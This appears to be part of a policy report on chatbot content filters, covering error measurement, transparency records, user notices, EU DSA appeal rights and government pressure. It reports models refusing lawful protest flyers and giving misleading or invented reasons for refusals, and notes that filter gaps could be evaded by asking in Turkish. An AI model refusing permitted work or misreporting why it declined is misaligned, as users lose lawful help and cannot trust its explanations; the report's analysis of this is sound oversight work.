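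Hateful answers that the filter misses are harder to measure than answers it wrongly blocks. People can review a sample of blocked answers and count the mistakes. But a random sample of 10,000 answers that the filter let through would contain, on average, less than one of the 800 hateful ones. The provider would have to sample more heavily from answers that scored just below the threshold, then adjust the estimate to correct for the uneven sampling. An auditor needs to know how the sample was chosen, because a provider that reviewed only a small random sample could truthfully report that it had found no hate.

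The record contains one bad reason. The provider rejected a second check of blocked answers because it would take four seconds. But the filter blocks only 12,196 of 10 million answers, so everyone else would notice no delay, and most people whose blocked answer was harmless would rather wait four seconds than get nothing. An auditor should reject this reason, and could only do so because the provider had to write it down.

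### What providers publish now

Providers already publish parts of such a record in different places. Usage policies list what users may not do. Behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, explain how the model should respond and why, often with better examples than a short record could include. System cards, the reports that companies release with new models, usually give test results for categories such as hate, and some show how often a model refuses harmless requests.

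OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes the company's enforcement methods, which include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, hash-matching (comparing files with known prohibited ones), human review and user reports. Users can learn from a list like this which methods might have stopped their request, but not which one did or how often it makes mistakes.

Readers usually can't trace a filter from its rule to its results. A behaviour document may permit reclaimed slurs while a separate classifier blocks them, and the system card may report tests run without that classifier. Providers also rarely say which milder measures they rejected, who approved the filter or what result would make them withdraw it. The most important omission is error rates on real traffic, by language and group. Providers can produce such figures. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its classifiers against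 chemical and biological weapons had raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

### Evasion and empty paperwork

Companies can object that disclosure helps people evade filters. The language table supports this objection, because anyone who wanted hateful text could learn from it to ask in Turkish. A published list of blocked phrases would help such people even more.

But most of the record gives evaders little help. They gain nothing from knowing who signed it or why the provider rejected a warning, and even the threshold is of little use to someone who can't see the scores. Under Article 42(5) of the DSA, a company can remove information from its public reports if publishing it would seriously weaken the service's security, but it must give regulators the full version and explain the removal. The provider could adopt a similar compromise by publishing its false-block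 rates at once and showing the miss rates only to regulators and auditors until it had improved the Turkish filter. It shouldn't keep the miss rates secret indefinitely, because Turkish speakers have an interest in knowing that the filter protects them poorly. For a filter against biological weapons, where a single evasion could be catastrophic, the public version of the record could reasonably be much shorter.

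The risk that records become a formality is more serious. A provider can copy the same paragraph about balancing safety and expression into fifty records, and its lawyers may prefer vague entries because a claimant could quote precise ones in court. The best protection is to include predictions that can turn out wrong. If the provider writes before launch that it expects a false-block rate below 0.1% in every language, that prediction can be checked against the first month's figures. It also helps to set a limit, such as 0.25%, above which a consequence follows automatically, because a fixed limit is harder to explain away than a promise to monitor.

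Outsiders can also check the figures. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's designation allows vetted researchers to request data on whether OpenAI's measures against systemic risks are adequate. This may be difficult in practice. PPC Land reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025.

A small company can't test a filter on 50,000 texts for every group, and it shouldn't have to if it uses a larger provider's filter unchanged. It could attach the provider's record and document only its own changes. A school that set its homework assistant to avoid a subject would have to write down only that rule, the reason for it and the name of the person who decided.

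### Why a chatbot can't reliably explain its refusal

Users who want to know why a chatbot refused will usually ask the chatbot. The model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that plausibly follow, though the explanation may sound as if someone had looked up the rule. The model normally has no record of which training examples made it refuse. If a separate filter blocked the original response, the model may have no record of that either.

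The Oversight Board's test of protest flyers shows that the explanations users receive for refusals can be misleading. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and one reply included the statement that such material can be illegal in some places, including China. But it produced all five flyers against President Erdoğan, although Turkey punishes people who insult him. DeepSeek-V3 refused a flyer about the Saudi government partly because it might violate "international norms regarding interference in sovereign states", but those norms restrain governments, not individual protesters.

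The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is also an unreliable account, according to the Board. An explanation may still be correct, for example when the model repeats a rule from its system prompt. But the user can't tell a repeated rule from an invented one, and may give up on a lawful flyer because the chatbot mentioned a law that doesn't apply.

The notice should therefore come from the software around the model wherever possible, because that software has a record of whether a prompt check, an answer check or a rule for a particular country stopped the request. When the model itself refuses, there may be no such record. The provider could use another classifier to recognise the refusal and link to the most relevant published rule, but it should tell users that this is only a likely reason and that it can't be certain why the model declined.

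### What a useful notice contains

Article 17 of the DSA, which requires hosting services to give reasons for restricting users' content, is a good template for explaining a chatbot's filtering decisions to users. Its statement of reasons covers what the company restricted, where and for how long, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or contract term applied, and how the user can challenge the decision.

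A chatbot's notice can be much shorter. For the hate-speech filter, it might read: "Our automatic filter stopped this answer because it resembled hate speech. This is our own rule, not a law. The filter makes mistakes. You can add context or ask a person to review the decision." The notice could link to the full rule and a reference number for the request.

The notice should state whether a law or a company policy is the reason for the block, because this affects what users can do about it. They can try a competitor if the reason is company policy, but may need a lawyer or a member of parliament if it is a law. If a business customer runs the service, the notice should also state whether the customer or the provider set the rule. Otherwise a pupil may complain to OpenAI about an instruction that her school wrote.

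The notice shouldn't accuse the user. In the invented example, a Turkish speaker whose answer the filter blocks has probably done nothing wrong, so telling her that she has "violated our hate policy" would usually be false and insulting. The notice also shouldn't replace help. Someone who mentions suicide needs a humane reply and a crisis number before a reference to the terms of use.

Users most need a notice when a product gives a partial answer or redirects them. One sentence, such as "I left out the quantities", is enough, and it is far more informative than an answer that just seems vague. Providers can withhold the detail that triggered a block if it would help someone build a weapon, but they can almost always disclose that they blocked something.

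### Whether EU law gives users reasons and an appeal

The DSA gives ChatGPT's users no clear right to such a notice, or to an appeal when ChatGPT refuses a request. Article 17 applies only to hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. ChatGPT is legally a search engine, and the DSA classifies search engines as intermediaries but doesn't specify whether they count as hosting services.

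In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that search engines are hosting services, because they store queries to personalise results and because EU lawmakers rejected a proposal to give them a category of their own. They also treat ChatGPT as a hosting service in its own right, because it keeps users' prompts so that they can return to earlier conversations. This argument is stronger for ChatGPT than for an ordinary search engine, since many users expect to find their old chats but few want a search engine to remember a routine query such as a train time.

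Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 17 probably doesn't cover an ordinary refusal. It applies when a company restricts information "provided by the recipient of the service", such as by deleting or hiding a post. When ChatGPT refuses to write a flyer, the user's prompt usually remains on the screen. The flyer would have been the model's output, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that such outputs don't meet the definition of hosting. Article 17 also covers suspending the service "in part". A user could argue that a refusal does this, but the phrase fits the loss of a feature, such as image generation, better than one failed request.

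Article 20, on complaints, is narrower still because it applies only to online platforms, which spread users' information to the public. A private chat doesn't do that, but custom GPTs might. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users create with their own instructions and files, and can make available to everyone. Lorente and Gardhouse think public custom GPTs meet the definition of a platform. OpenAI could reply that they are a minor, purely ancillary feature of ChatGPT, and the definition excludes such features under certain conditions.

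| What happens | Reasons under Article 17 | Complaint under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refuses a request, or a filter blocks the answer | Probably not | No |
| ChatGPT changes the answer without saying so | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI suspends an account over the user's prompts | Yes, if ChatGPT is a hosting service | Only if ChatGPT also counts as a platform |
| OpenAI removes a public custom GPT | Yes | Probably |

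A user who loses a shared custom GPT has better protection than one whose requests ChatGPT refuses a hundred times, because the law was designed for companies that take down other people's posts. This difference makes little sense if the purpose is to protect expression.

OpenAI may already offer more than the DSA requires. Its page on the act mentions moderation decisions and appeals. In the letter with its 2025 transparency report, OpenAI also says it is reporting under Article 24(1), one of the rules for platforms. The company might regard part of its service as a platform, or it might only prefer to report more than it must.

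Some weaker rights apply to every intermediary. Article 12 requires a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, so users of ChatGPT's search function should be able to reach a person. Article 14 requires intermediaries to explain in their terms any restrictions on what users provide, including the use of algorithms and human review. Neither article forces OpenAI to reconsider a refusal. Users can also complain to the national regulator, but the German regulator acted on only 1.3% of complaints in its first year, according to PPC Land.

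The Council of Europe's guidance note asks states to ensure effective remedies when generative AI unduly restricts expression, and to help people obtain the evidence they need. Its suggestions include a meaningful explanation, the right to download one's prompts and outputs, and access to alternative products. It also suggests that regulators should be able to suspend a product until the company has corrected it, but that would be a drastic response to over-blocking because it would stop everyone from using the product.

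### An appeal that could work

OpenAI already lets adults contest an age estimate, and providers could offer a similar procedure for blocked answers. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets sensible standards: complaints are free, users have at least six months to make them, and qualified staff supervise the decisions. Users who are still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body, although its decision isn't binding.

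The cost of reviewing appeals depends on how many people appeal. If users appealed 5% of the 12,196 blocks in the invented example and each review took ten minutes, the provider would need about 100 hours of work a month, less than one full-time job. A chatbot a thousand times larger would need more than 600 reviewers. Its provider could use a second model to reverse the obvious mistakes first and leave the disputed cases to people.

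Reviewers also need to see what the filter blocked. The provider could keep the prompt and the answer for two weeks, then delete them unless the user appeals. Two weeks is shorter than the six months in Article 20, but private conversations are more sensitive than public posts, and few people will still want the answer after six months. Reviewers should handle urgent requests first, such as a flyer for that weekend's protest.

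If an appeal succeeds, the user should get the answer, and the provider should count the mistake in the filter's record. If a separate filter blocked finished text, the provider can simply release it. If the model itself refused, there is no text to release, so the reviewer could resend the request with an instruction that the rules permit it, and pass the case to the people who train the next model.

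### Notice of government demands

Appeals do little if a government has secretly influenced the rule. The Oversight Board therefore wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training through the period after release. It also wants them to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law. When a legal restriction affects an answer, the notice should name the country and the restriction. The Board's summary extends this recommendation on notices to company policies and informal government pressure.

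Informal pressure is the most important of these and the least likely to appear in a notice. Unlike a formal order, a phone call from a minister's office gives the company nothing to cite and a court nothing to review. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the minister also has a strong reason to describe the change as its own policy. Requiring companies to log such contacts and show the log to auditors would be more realistic than relying on them to tell each user.

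Companies can notify users of formal government demands, as Meta has shown. The Board recommended that Meta tell users when it had removed a post because of a government request. Meta did so in 2024 and published evidence that the notices had reached users.

AI companies' existing figures don't show how often governments try to change what their products write. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts government requests for user data in the first half of 2026: 620 for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's *Transparency Report* for 2024 says the company received no requests from EU member states under Article 9 of the DSA, which deals with orders against illegal content. That figure doesn't cover governments outside the EU or requests officials made without an order.

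The Board also wants providers to use a standard form, such as a system card, to tell business customers and governments that build on their models about their safety measures. Without this information, a charity that builds a campaigning tool on one of these models could discover only after launch that the tool won't generate criticism of certain kings.

Sometimes a model picks up a restriction from its training data, so there is no demand to disclose. The Board asks companies to look for such patterns, report them and correct them. Before each release, a provider could ask its model for flyers criticising Trump, Erdoğan and Xi, and add the results to the filter's record. If the model often refused to criticise one of them, the provider could warn users, even if it didn't yet know why.
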